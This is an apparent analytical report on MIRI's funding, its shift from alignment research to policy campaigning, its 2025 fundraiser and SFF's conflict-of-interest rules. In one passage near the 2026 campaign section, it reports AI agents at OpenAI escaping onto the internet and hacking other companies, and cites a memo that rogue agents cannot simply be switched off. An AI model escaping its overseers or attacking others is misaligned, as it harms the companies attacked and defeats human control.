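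Tallinn could also have given money anonymously, without MIRI including it in his total, but the accounts limit how much. Leaving out the two large gifts, the $3.85M expected from Open Philanthropy for 2021, and the restricted money of 2023 to 2025, MIRI received about $5.6M in new gifts and grants over the five years. Even if all of that came from Tallinn, he would still have paid for only 17% of MIRI's work. The payment dates of Open Philanthropy's grant are uncertain, but if none of it arrived in 2021, the limit would rise only to 28%.

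There is no sign that Tallinn was the anonymous investor of 2021, and MIRI lists the two as separate donors. If he were the investor, the result would be very different, because that gift alone equals 47% of MIRI's spending.

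## Why did MIRI turn to policy and public communication, and did money play a part?

MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023 because its leaders no longer expected technical research to make AI safe in time, and because the public had begun to take the danger more seriously than those leaders had predicted. Money does not seem to have prompted the change. MIRI gave up its main research programme in the year of its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, and it had enough savings to cover several years of spending when it began to campaign. Those savings made the change easier, because MIRI could spend two years looking for a new plan without having to persuade donors to pay for one.

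### The research programme that failed

In 2017 MIRI started a new set of research projects that became its main work, ahead of agent foundations. MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year because the new projects depended much more on hands-on programming. It kept most of the results private, so outsiders know the researchers' goals but little about what they built.

Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers so that its answers improve. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and people find it hard to inspect. MIRI wanted a different way to build powerful AI that would let people understand how a system thinks and give it the goals they intend. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes part of the aim as "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization".

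In December 2020 Soares, then executive director, reported that the programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep working mainly on it. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was scaling the work back and looking for "new angles of attack". The research push of 2020 and 2021, which an employee called fruitless in the comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, may have been the last stage of the same programme or a separate, later attempt.

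MIRI also continued its agent foundations research, and published much more of it. In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with how to reason when the true explanation may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

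MIRI listed several possible next steps, all of them technical: becoming a home for many different research approaches, committing to one new approach, or carrying ideas from the failed programme into later work. So losing faith in the programme did not lead MIRI straight to campaigning.

### Two years without a main plan

Yudkowsky and Soares were still looking for a better plan in 2021 and 2022. MIRI later said that it had meanwhile given smaller-scale support to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 programme, debated with others working on AI risk, and written up its background views. It also helped set up a shared office for other groups, including the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI didn't try to enlarge it.

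The two men became more pessimistic about everyone's research, including MIRI's. They thought most people in the field were working on problems unrelated to the main difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky opened it by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard", which was close to what he had written seriously a few months earlier.

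MIRI stopped its newsletter that July and did not resume it until April 2024. It had little to tell its supporters about a new direction and was not asking them for money.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Both were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and these staff now thought it more likely that developers could build an AI capable of destroying the world with few or no further advances in algorithms.

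The public reaction was a more pleasant surprise for MIRI. In March 2023 TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI had mainly addressed technical people who might do research themselves, but it now saw that many non-specialists readily took the danger seriously.

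MIRI announced in October that its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, was taking over its leadership as chief executive, while Soares became president. In December Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. In his *Written statement* to the forum, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as an organisation that studied the technical side of making AI safe. Less than two months later, he told MIRI's supporters that this research would probably no longer be its top priority.

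### The strategy of 2024

Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024 listed three objectives:

1. Policy: make it more likely that major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand far better how to control it.
2. Communication: explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
3. Research: continue some technical alignment work, and add research that supports the other two.

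If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's status as a charity limits its political work, so it planned to cooperate closely with groups that can lobby more freely.

Bourgon wrote that campaigning seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI's hopes for research had collapsed, so a modest rise in its hopes for policy was enough to change its priorities.

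Gretta Duleba, who had joined as communications manager in 2023, explained the public side of the plan in May 2024. MIRI wanted to reach policymakers, the people who advise them on risk (especially those with national security experience) and the general public. It would also keep talking to technical experts, who could hold its arguments to a higher standard. Duleba rejected advice from several people that MIRI should be more diplomatic, because many other organisations already made the case for caution in milder terms and because she thought that only the full message could persuade governments to act so drastically.

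The team planned to begin with material that would last for years, including a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online supplement. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, since the limits on his time and energy were already limiting its work. Duleba said the plan was held back mainly by a shortage of staff.

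### The end of the agent foundations team

Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had originally sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time.

MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that MIRI would only host, like AI Impacts, but they decided to part ways. MIRI has since received grants as a host for the Eisenstat Research Program, presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, an agent foundations researcher, so it evidently did not object to hosting in general.

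Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported that the decision and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his year. He had been out of work for over a month and was asking readers for monthly donations. He planned to keep working on how an agent can trust its successors, one of the problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda.

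Demski also criticised the secrecy of MIRI's earlier work. He accepted it for research that might make AI more dangerous, but thought it had slowed MIRI down by depriving researchers of outside feedback. There had always been an idea that "something would happen" if they discovered something good enough, but he never understood what. The 2017 programme may therefore have failed partly because of how MIRI ran it, which would make its failure weaker evidence that the problem is hopeless.

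### Was dropping the research a mistake?

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently hired to manage research, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better at research than at public persuasion. She wanted it to produce technical work, ideally backed by experiments, that could convince regulators, government scientists and the leaders of AI companies. She also expected more from influencing those companies and building agreement among researchers than from new laws in the next one to three years.

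One reader of the update thought researchers could solve alignment within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and Einstein made rapid progress once he gave up that assumption. A lack of results from a few like-minded people might show only that they shared the same wrong ideas.

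Most of MIRI's researchers did not expect to have much less time than that. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away, and their mean estimate was 14.6 years. So the disagreement seems to be more about how likely a conceptual breakthrough is than about how much time is left. The history of physics shows that a stalled field can suddenly advance, but not how often this happens, and MIRI thought that waiting for a breakthrough could lead to everyone's death.

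A MIRI employee who was sympathetic to this reader added that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he did not believe that researchers would fail to solve alignment in time. Another reader worried about MIRI's credibility if alignment research appeared to succeed. The employee replied that MIRI also used other arguments, and that it wanted to keep making this one because it believed the argument was true.

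Other critics accepted the campaign but did not see why MIRI had to lose the team for it. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not support the research people would need to do during it. A MIRI employee answered that the leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was personally glad it existed. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including work that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

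Another reason Yudkowsky and Soares have low hopes is that they think people should find ways to enhance their own intelligence before trying to align a superintelligence. The critic had anticipated this, and argued that even much smarter people would want as much earlier work as possible.

This is a better argument for keeping the team than against putting policy first. A few theorists would presumably have used a modest part of MIRI's budget, and their work would become more useful if MIRI achieved the halt it wanted. But the team may have been better off elsewhere. One person had drafted an open letter against the decision, then changed their mind after talking to the researchers. At their own institution, the researchers could raise money and choose their own projects, and would no longer work for leaders who expected little of them.

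A new group, AFFINE, applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only fairly small sums. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat later joined a new agent foundations team at an organisation called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen, a leading member, wrote that the group would continue in the spirit of MIRI's team and hoped to use AI to speed up its research. But he thought its work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon and, like MIRI, he generally ranked efforts to delay superintelligence above technical safety research.

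A harsher critic, commenting on the EA Forum copy of MIRI's strategy update, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. Nobody seems to have measured how many people it discouraged. Its political influence is a little easier to judge, because MIRI has had several years to try to gain it.

### The governance team, the book and the draft agreement

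MIRI's Technical Governance Team began in 2024 by answering government requests for comment, including on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST and a proposal by four senators for reducing AI risks. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also mentions a response on how the government should buy AI systems. The team also took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, where it tried to make the rules cover the danger of AI systems pursuing harmful goals.

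The public saw little else from MIRI that year. When a reader complained that the end-of-year update barely described what MIRI had done, a staff member replied that most of the effort had gone into hiring, starting new teams, moving to a larger office and preparing longer projects (MIRI had already mentioned a book in the update).

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to MIRI, interviews with them drew millions of views, and several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. The book lost money, so it was a campaign expense rather than a way to raise funds.

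MIRI posted a draft treaty with explanatory notes to accompany the book. On 18 November, its Technical Governance Team published a longer report containing a sample international agreement. In separate posts, the team's researchers explained where they had set the limits on the computing power used for training, and answered the objection that countries would cheat by running secret projects.

An agreement of this kind depends on verification. The team had earlier examined how governments could track AI chips, check that nobody was using them for large-scale training, and test how capable existing AI systems are. It had also compared four ways the world might govern AI, and it thought every option except a worldwide halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

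### The campaign in 2026

The communications team grew from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. In the newsletter that announced this, MIRI (2026) asked supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of AI. Two MIRI staff appeared in the film, but MIRI had not helped to make it. MIRI also offered help, possibly including money, to people who wanted to hire a whole cinema.

Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers in briefing Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. In January Representative Brad Sherman had held up their book at a congressional hearing, and he later cited it when he announced that he was working on a bill to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed the bill but thought a law in one country would not be enough.

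MIRI also started a daily news service, AI StopWatch. Its writers cover extinction, but also jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content, in the hope that readers who come for those other subjects will later consider MIRI's larger warning. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists other work from that spring, including an article in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a worldwide halt, and six governance papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

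Soares planned to speak at a protest in San Francisco in March, and several colleagues planned to attend. The 2024 strategy had left protests to other groups, though it noted that some staff joined them as individuals. By 2026 MIRI was advertising marches in its newsletters.

In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. They recounted how AI agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet that year and hacked other companies. MIRI later posted a memo disputing that a company or government could simply switch off a rogue agent, and another, updated in October, collecting signs that China is willing to negotiate. In a further post, MIRI wrote that a global conversation on AI had begun, and pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees.

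MIRI has gained access to politicians and a large audience, but it has not obtained the agreement it wants. Sanders said in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. MIRI's effect on public opinion is also hard to separate from that of the AI incidents.

### What changed in staff and spending

| Period | Main work or change | Staff | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
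| 2020 | The 2017 research programme fails | About 20 researchers at the start of the year | $7.72M |
| 2021 to 2022 | Search for a new plan | Some researchers leave | $6.81M, then $5.33M |
| 2023 | Turn to policy and communication | Duleba arrives; Bourgon takes over | $6.88M |
| 2024 | New strategy and governance work | Agent foundations team leaves | $6.51M |
| 2025 | Book and draft agreement | About seven in communications, with Yudkowsky and Soares | $7.66M |
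| 2026 | Larger public campaign | Communications team grows from 5 to 13 | $8M (forecast in late 2025) |

MIRI's spending fell by 31% between 2020 and 2022, then returned to nearly its 2020 level by 2025 as MIRI built different teams. The yearly totals include projects that MIRI hosts, so they only roughly indicate what each step cost.

For 2026, MIRI expected to spend about $3.2M on outreach, $2.3M on research and $2.6M on operations. Much of the research money was for the governance team, so technical alignment research had become a small part of the budget.

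### Did MIRI change its mind about what could work?

MIRI's leaders expressed doubts about the research before they cut it, and they cut it when they could afford to continue, as we would expect if a change of mind was the cause. Soares announced the failure of the 2017 programme in December 2020, when MIRI had enough money for about 15 months' spending and its 2021 budget still included half of Open Philanthropy's last award. MIRI described its funding situation as good and chose not to hold a fundraiser (MIRI 2020).

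Five months later, the two cryptocurrency gifts brought in almost $20M. MIRI could have used some of that money to rebuild its research team, but the team kept shrinking. At the end of 2022, just before MIRI turned to the public, its net assets could cover nearly four and a half years of spending. Without the time-restricted funds, they could still cover more than two years at the same rate.

The agent foundations team left in a year when MIRI had less money and at first expected its reserves to fall below its two-year target. The reserves ended the year just above the target because MIRI spent less than planned and its investments did well. Demski had good reason to be critical, but he too attributed the decision to MIRI's strategy. Thiergart's objections were also about what would work best, and she did not mention a lack of money.

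Most of this evidence comes from MIRI, which would prefer to explain its decisions by principle. But Soares published his pessimism long before there was a new strategy to justify, and announcing that a major programme has failed is a poor way to attract donors. The events of 2023 explain why MIRI, which by then had no main plan, began campaigning when it did. A change of mind explains the whole sequence better than either explanation based on money.

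### Did MIRI lose the funder of its research?

The loss of Open Philanthropy's support came too late to explain why MIRI gave up on its programme. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI only ten months before Soares's announcement, and MIRI could expect about as much from it in 2021 as in 2020. In his review of 2020, Bourgon counted $4.38M from Open Philanthropy, about $1.1M from other contributors and $903,000 from SFF, $20,000 more than SFF's list shows.

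MIRI spent the least in 2022, roughly the first year without Open Philanthropy's money, but other evidence suggests that losing this funder was not why it cut its spending. It had announced the cuts in 2020, had far larger savings than before, and increased its spending by 29% in 2023 without a new grant from Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2024) gave its smaller research ambitions as one reason it had not needed to raise money.

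MIRI's change of direction may even have contributed to the loss of Open Philanthropy's funding, rather than resulting from it. Open Philanthropy made its 2020 award when MIRI was planning to hire about ten more researchers. Within the year, MIRI had publicly given up on the main work those researchers would have joined. Open Philanthropy's staff could have read this about a year before the grant ran out, and it would have been a sensible reason not to renew. There is no public evidence that they decided on that basis.

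Money could still have played a small part in the departure of the agent foundations team. By 2024 MIRI was receiving very little in donations, so it had to pay theorists and new communications staff from the same shrinking savings. With a large yearly grant, it might have kept both. But Duleba had said that the communications plan lacked staff, and MIRI's leaders had turned down the option of separate funding for the theorists.

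### Did new funders prefer advocacy?

MIRI does not seem to have changed course to please new donors, since none appeared before the change or soon after it. It received very little money for its own work in 2023 and 2024, from SFF's donors or anyone else. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but called it off because it still had enough in reserve.

MIRI did not know whether the new strategy would be popular with donors. At the end of 2024 it thought fundraising might become easier, because "don't build it yet" is simpler to explain than mathematical research. It also thought fundraising might become harder, in which case it would have to scale back its plans drastically. A year later it still did not know how many past funders would support the communications and governance work. A donor could have encouraged MIRI privately in 2023, but it would then be strange for MIRI to express so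 much uncertainty in two successive appeals.

The large gifts came after MIRI had chosen its new direction. SFF announced its pledge in 2025, and Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave in early 2026, more than two years after the change. These donors may well have preferred advocacy, but they were supporting an existing strategy.

Their money probably did affect how quickly MIRI could expand it. In late 2025 MIRI was unsure, partly because of its budget, whether it would hire one or two more people for communications or many more. After the new donations, MIRI wrote that it could be much more confident about hiring. Some of the people who had joined by March 2026 may have been on their way before the money arrived, but keeping a team of 13 on the reserves MIRI had in December would have been much harder.

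## Who gave when MIRI asked for money again in 2025?

MIRI's appeal in December 2025 brought in about $3.4M, a little over half of what it had asked for. About 350 donors gave $1.8M, and Tallinn matched $1.6M of it through SFF. Two larger gifts followed in early 2026: $2.9M from an anonymous donor and $10M from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz gave about three-fifths of the $16.3M that MIRI raised in those few months.

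### Why MIRI asked for $6M

MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10M in reserve if nobody gave anything more. With spending of $8M forecast for 2026, that was short of its two-year target by:

(2 × $8M) − $10M = $6M.

MIRI hoped to get $4.4M of this from donors and $1.6M from SFF's pledge. It also set a stretch goal of $10M. If MIRI grew quickly, it might spend $10M a year or more, and reaching the stretch goal would have covered two years at that rate, or $20M in total.

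The $8M budget included $0.6M to $1M for new staff. MIRI wanted someone to follow AI news and help coordinate responses to it, someone to measure which arguments work on people, and someone to keep in touch with journalists, allied groups and safety teams at AI companies. It also wanted people with policy experience, because its chief executive, president and governance researchers were handling most meetings with policymakers themselves.

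MIRI's expected reserves would have lasted 15 months at the forecast rate of spending, so a poor fundraising result would mainly have meant hiring fewer people and asking for money again sooner.

### What the pledge meant for a donor

SFF's pledge gave people an extra reason to donate, but its strength depended on what everyone else did. If donations ended below the $1,607,000 limit, one more dollar brought MIRI two. If they ended above it, MIRI would collect the whole pledge anyway, and one more dollar was worth only itself. For a small donor who put the chance of a shortfall at *p*, the average value of a dollar to MIRI was:

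$1 + (*p* × $1).

Someone who thought a shortfall 80% likely could expect each dollar to bring MIRI $1.80. At 10%, it would bring $1.10.

The matching offer seems to have been genuine. During the fundraiser, someone who works part-time for SFF explained that any part of the pledge MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn. Donors are often suspicious of matching offers because the matching donor may plan to give the full sum whatever happens.

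Tallinn could then have given that money to other organisations, so the match was an incentive only for donors who thought MIRI would use it better than those organisations would.

The same SFF worker guessed that MIRI would have received somewhat less, though not a lot less, if it had asked for an ordinary grant. If so, MIRI gave up a fairly safe grant for the chance of a slightly larger one.

The early deadline added to the risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced 29 matching pledges in 2025, and 25 of them ran until at least the following March. MIRI's ended on 31 December. SFF tells applicants that an early deadline can make donors feel more urgency, but a later one leaves more time to raise the money. Because SFF also matches gifts from rich individuals, the $2.9M that MIRI's anonymous donor offered in January could have released the entire pledge if the deadline had been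 in March, as long as the money arrived in time and did not come from Tallinn.

### How close MIRI came to missing the match

Around the middle of December, MIRI's public counter stood at $547,024. Half of that was matching money, so donors had given about $273,500. One reader calculated that at this pace donors would have given $368,000 by the deadline, and MIRI would lose more than $1.2M of the pledge. This reader had just donated about $1,000, was advertising the fundraiser on Twitter, and wondered why MIRI's staff were not trying harder. Another reader guessed that MIRI had funders ready to step in if the appeal failed. The SFF worker thought that a weak response from donors could also make SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI in later rounds.

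The forecast was far too low, because most of the money came in the last week:

| Date of donation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
| From 25 December, except the 31st | $705,157 | 39% |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |
| **Total** | **$1,802,437** | |

On the morning of 25 December, MIRI was still $1,092,147 short of the full match. MIRI wrote that many donors rallied at the end to help it secure the money. Some of them would probably have given then anyway, since 31 December is also the last day for Americans to make gifts that count towards that year's taxes.

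MIRI's final total is $195,437 above the limit, but the real margin may have been much smaller. MIRI's first count, in January, came to just over $1.6M. The total rose to $1.8M after MIRI added cheques that donors had posted before the deadline, employers' matching gifts, grants from donor-advised funds and other money that arrived in the first quarter of 2026.

MIRI could properly count this money towards December in its accounts, but SFF's matching rules depend on when the money arrives. If SFF applied them strictly, much of the late money did not qualify, and MIRI may have earned the last of the pledge by a margin of a few thousand dollars. MIRI reports that it secured the full match.

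### Who gave in December

MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the $1.8M, and 195 new ones, who gave 38%. That is an average of about $7,200 per returning donor and $3,500 per new one. MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one donor, so the true number of donors is probably a little higher and the averages a little lower.

MIRI describes these donors as small, but around 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more. All 18 people it thanks by name are also on its list of top contributors. Three of them, Edwin Evans, Richard Schwall and Blake Borgeson, have totals above $500,000, including any matching money their gifts attracted.

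The 155 returning donors are only about 3% of everyone who has ever given to MIRI. But many of the others gave small amounts long ago, so their absence is weak evidence that they disapprove of the new strategy. More encouragingly for MIRI, over half of the donors were giving for the first time, and some had presumably heard of MIRI through its book and interviews.

The fundraiser was the most successful in MIRI's history but still ended $2.6M below its goal. MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices may have contributed to the shortfall, because cryptocurrency holders had given it a lot in boom years. That is plausible, given how much of its money came from two such donors in 2021.

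In the EA Forum comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the past several years. The reader thought MIRI's secrecy might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI does publish some of this, but wants to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee wrote that donors who want to pay for a specific, measurable result should give less of their money to MIRI, and that most EA Forum readers are donors of this kind.

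A commenter then pointed out that other organisations, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, also change projects often and still have to tell funders which ones worked. The employee named the agent foundations team and the book as clear successes, but found it hard to draw lessons from them for future projects.

MIRI may have good reasons for working this way, but it makes a public appeal harder. A rich donor can spend hours talking to MIRI's leaders before deciding to trust them, whereas most people who might give $500 have only the published record. The employee also mentioned allies who were willing to fund specific projects if MIRI fell short.

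### The gifts of early 2026

In January an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9M to complete the fundraiser. By MIRI's count at the time, donors had given just over $1.6M and SFF's pledge added another $1.6M, which left a gap of about $2.8M. The donor probably chose the amount to cover this gap. Moskovitz gave $10M shortly afterwards.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
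| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1,802,437 | 11% |
| SFF's matching pledge, from Tallinn | $1,607,000 | 10% |
| **Total** | **$16,309,437** | |

SFF supplied 47% of the money raised by the fundraiser itself, but a few weeks later Moskovitz gave more than six times SFF's pledge. The December figures alone therefore make SFF look far more important to MIRI than it was.

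His gift was also larger than Open Philanthropy's largest grant, which was $7.7M, and would pay for 15 months of MIRI's work at the spending rate forecast for 2026. The only larger known gift to MIRI was the anonymous cryptocurrency donation of 2021.

MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the two later gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Starting from the $10M it had expected to hold, the increase is slightly smaller:

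($10M + $16.3M) ÷ $10M ≈ 2.6.

Even so, $26.3M would last more than three years at $8M a year. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money because it had missed its goal, but it no longer needed to.

### Did the $10M come from Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving?

The gift looks like Moskovitz's own decision. MIRI names only him and thanks him by his first name, without mentioning Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name by then). MIRI does name organisations when they are the donors, as it did with SFF in the same announcement.

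MIRI's list of top contributors, which it updated on 30 April 2026, has no entry for Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving. We can conclude little from this, because MIRI leaves out donors who do not want recognition and may not have added the gift yet.

It is also unclear which account the money came from. Moskovitz could have paid it himself, through Good Ventures or through a donor-advised fund, and in any of these cases could have decided without Coefficient Giving's staff. A recommendation from the staff would suggest that the organisation had changed its mind about MIRI, but there is no sign of one. The gift is therefore evidence of Moskovitz's view of MIRI in 2026, but very little evidence of the staff's view.

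Moskovitz does not appear to have explained the gift publicly. The anonymous donor had already taken the fundraiser past $6M, so his money paid for something closer to the faster growth MIRI had described in its stretch goal. He may have been impressed by the book, more worried about AI than before, or persuaded by someone at MIRI, but these are guesses.

### Moskovitz's part in SFF's 2026 round

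Later that year Moskovitz also became a major funder of SFF's main round. When SFF invited applications, it named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute $14M to $28M. By mid-November it had finished the round and reported a total of $63.64M.

SFF does not explain on its home page or in its list of grants how Moskovitz came to take part. He presumably joined after SFF had invited applications. SFF had told applicants that it might show their proposals to other funders who could be interested, and he may have become involved that way. SFF had also combined several funders' money in earlier rounds, so it would not have needed a new process for him.

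The grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the round total about $34.1M from Tallinn and $29.0M from Moskovitz. SFF recommended $34.3M of grants in 2025, all from Tallinn, so he gave almost the same amount in both years. Moskovitz's money therefore added to Tallinn's overall giving rather than replacing it.

Tallinn contributed to all 115 grants on the list, and Moskovitz to 70 of them. Tallinn made all the matching pledges, so none of Moskovitz's money depended on what the recipients could raise elsewhere. His largest grant was $3,011,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure. He also gave $1,360,000 to Palisade Research and $480,000 to PauseAI Global.

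These grants fit his support for MIRI, but they are weaker evidence of what he personally wanted to fund. SFF's recommenders did much of the choosing, and his money also went to projects far from MIRI's concerns, including $1,168,000 for a foundation that works on extending human life.

MIRI received nothing for its own work in this round. Moskovitz supplied 79% of the money for the two projects MIRI hosts, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program.

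Moskovitz did largely replace Tallinn as the funder of the Eisenstat programme. In 2026 Tallinn gave it about a ninth of what he had given in 2025, and Moskovitz supplied the rest of that year's award. If the programme continues Sam Eisenstat's earlier research, Moskovitz is again helping to pay for agent foundations, the field whose usefulness Open Philanthropy's staff had doubted ten years earlier.

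SFF planned to announce its three smaller rounds on other causes by the end of November, but none obviously fits MIRI's current work.

### Has MIRI asked for money again?

MIRI does not seem to have started another fundraiser by early November 2026. The latest posts on its updates page at that time were about its policy work, its news service and the book, and none announced an appeal or another large gift. MIRI could still hold a fundraiser in December, when it held the last one.

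Whether it needs one depends on how fast its spending has grown. If MIRI began 2026 with $26.3M and spends $8M during the year, it will end with about $18M, slightly more than two years' spending at that rate. If it spends $10M and expects to keep doing so, it will end with about $16M and need $20M to meet its target. Investment returns or unannounced gifts would raise both year-end balances.

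## Do MIRI's funders influence it?

There is no public sign that a donor has ever told MIRI what to research or say. But donors can influence an organisation without giving orders if its leaders avoid positions that might lose them the next gift. Two of MIRI's leaders helped run the SFF round that awarded it money. Two of its best-known donors also invested in a company whose work MIRI wants to halt.

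### MIRI's leaders as SFF recommenders

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were two of the six Main Track recommenders in SFF's 2025 round, in which MIRI won its matching pledge. They judged other applicants for money that MIRI, their employer, was also seeking.

SFF bars recommenders from giving money to applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest, which guards against the most obvious danger. In the second round of 2021, the whole group voted on each declared conflict, and a recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion. If SFF kept these rules in 2025, neither Bourgon nor Soares could direct money to MIRI.

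The published figures are what we would expect if the rules worked. Nearly all of MIRI's award came from the Freedom Track rather than the Main Track. Lightcone Infrastructure's award is also what we would expect. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track recommender, is on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to be Lightcone's parent organisation. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) names Lightcone as his top choice for donations but describes himself as conflicted about it. His track recommended $26,000 for Lightcone, while the Main Track recommended $1,245,000.

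In the same guide, Mowshowitz gives MIRI his highest confidence rating. He thinks donors should fund it to fight for a better future as it sees fit, though he sometimes disagrees with its approach. He probably accounts for a good part of the Freedom Track's support, and he does not seem to have wanted MIRI to change anything in return.

A recommender with a conflict of interest can still help their employer indirectly, even by accident. Suppose Cara works for a theory institute and cannot fund it. Dan has $100,000 to give in blocks of $50,000. He values the first block for a policy group at 10 and the second at 7, and the first block for the institute at 9 and the second at 8.

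If Cara ignores the policy group, Dan gives his first block to the policy group and his second to the institute. If Cara funds the policy group's first block herself, Dan values the next block there at only 7, so he gives both of his to the institute. The institute then receives $100,000 instead of $50,000. Cara has followed the rules throughout, and she may have funded the policy group just because she liked it.

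Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in 2025 unless the recommenders publish their valuations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets them do so, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and don't identify anonymous colleagues. Bourgon and Soares could address much of the suspicion by publishing theirs.

The rules also cannot remove the social pressure of working together. Recommenders meet for hours and try to persuade one another, and some may find it awkward to give a colleague's organisation a low value.

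Bourgon and Soares also gained some power over other groups. The Main Track directed $14.97M, so if its six members had equal shares, the two of them together directed:

2 × ($14.97M ÷ 6) ≈ $5M.

That is about three times what MIRI won. The true figure may be quite different, because Tallinn decides how much money each recommender directs. But the arrangement probably gave MIRI's leaders more influence over other applicants than it gave SFF over MIRI.

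Tallinn has known MIRI's people for well over a decade, and the rules for recommenders do not restrict him. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created SFF largely to have others decide on his donations, so that he could talk to people without worrying that they were trying to raise money from him. However, he can still change the final grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could make its safeguards easier to check. Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, covering how it defines, discloses and resolves conflicts. SFF's published guidance for its 2026 recommenders covers who invites them and which applications they must read, but does not appear to include a rule on conflicts of interest.

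A further group of insiders began advising on grants in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company that helps carry out SFF's grants, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked nine organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The organisations' opinions are not binding, although SFC at first mistakenly told recommenders that the panel could veto grants. SFC's staff and the funders can see each one's answers, but the applicants cannot.

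Four of the nine agreed to let SFC name them, and MIRI is not one of the four. The panel could matter to MIRI as an applicant, because experts disagree about whether public campaigns against AI do more good than harm. SFC also expects to refuse more grants if AI makes the world more chaotic.

### What Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic

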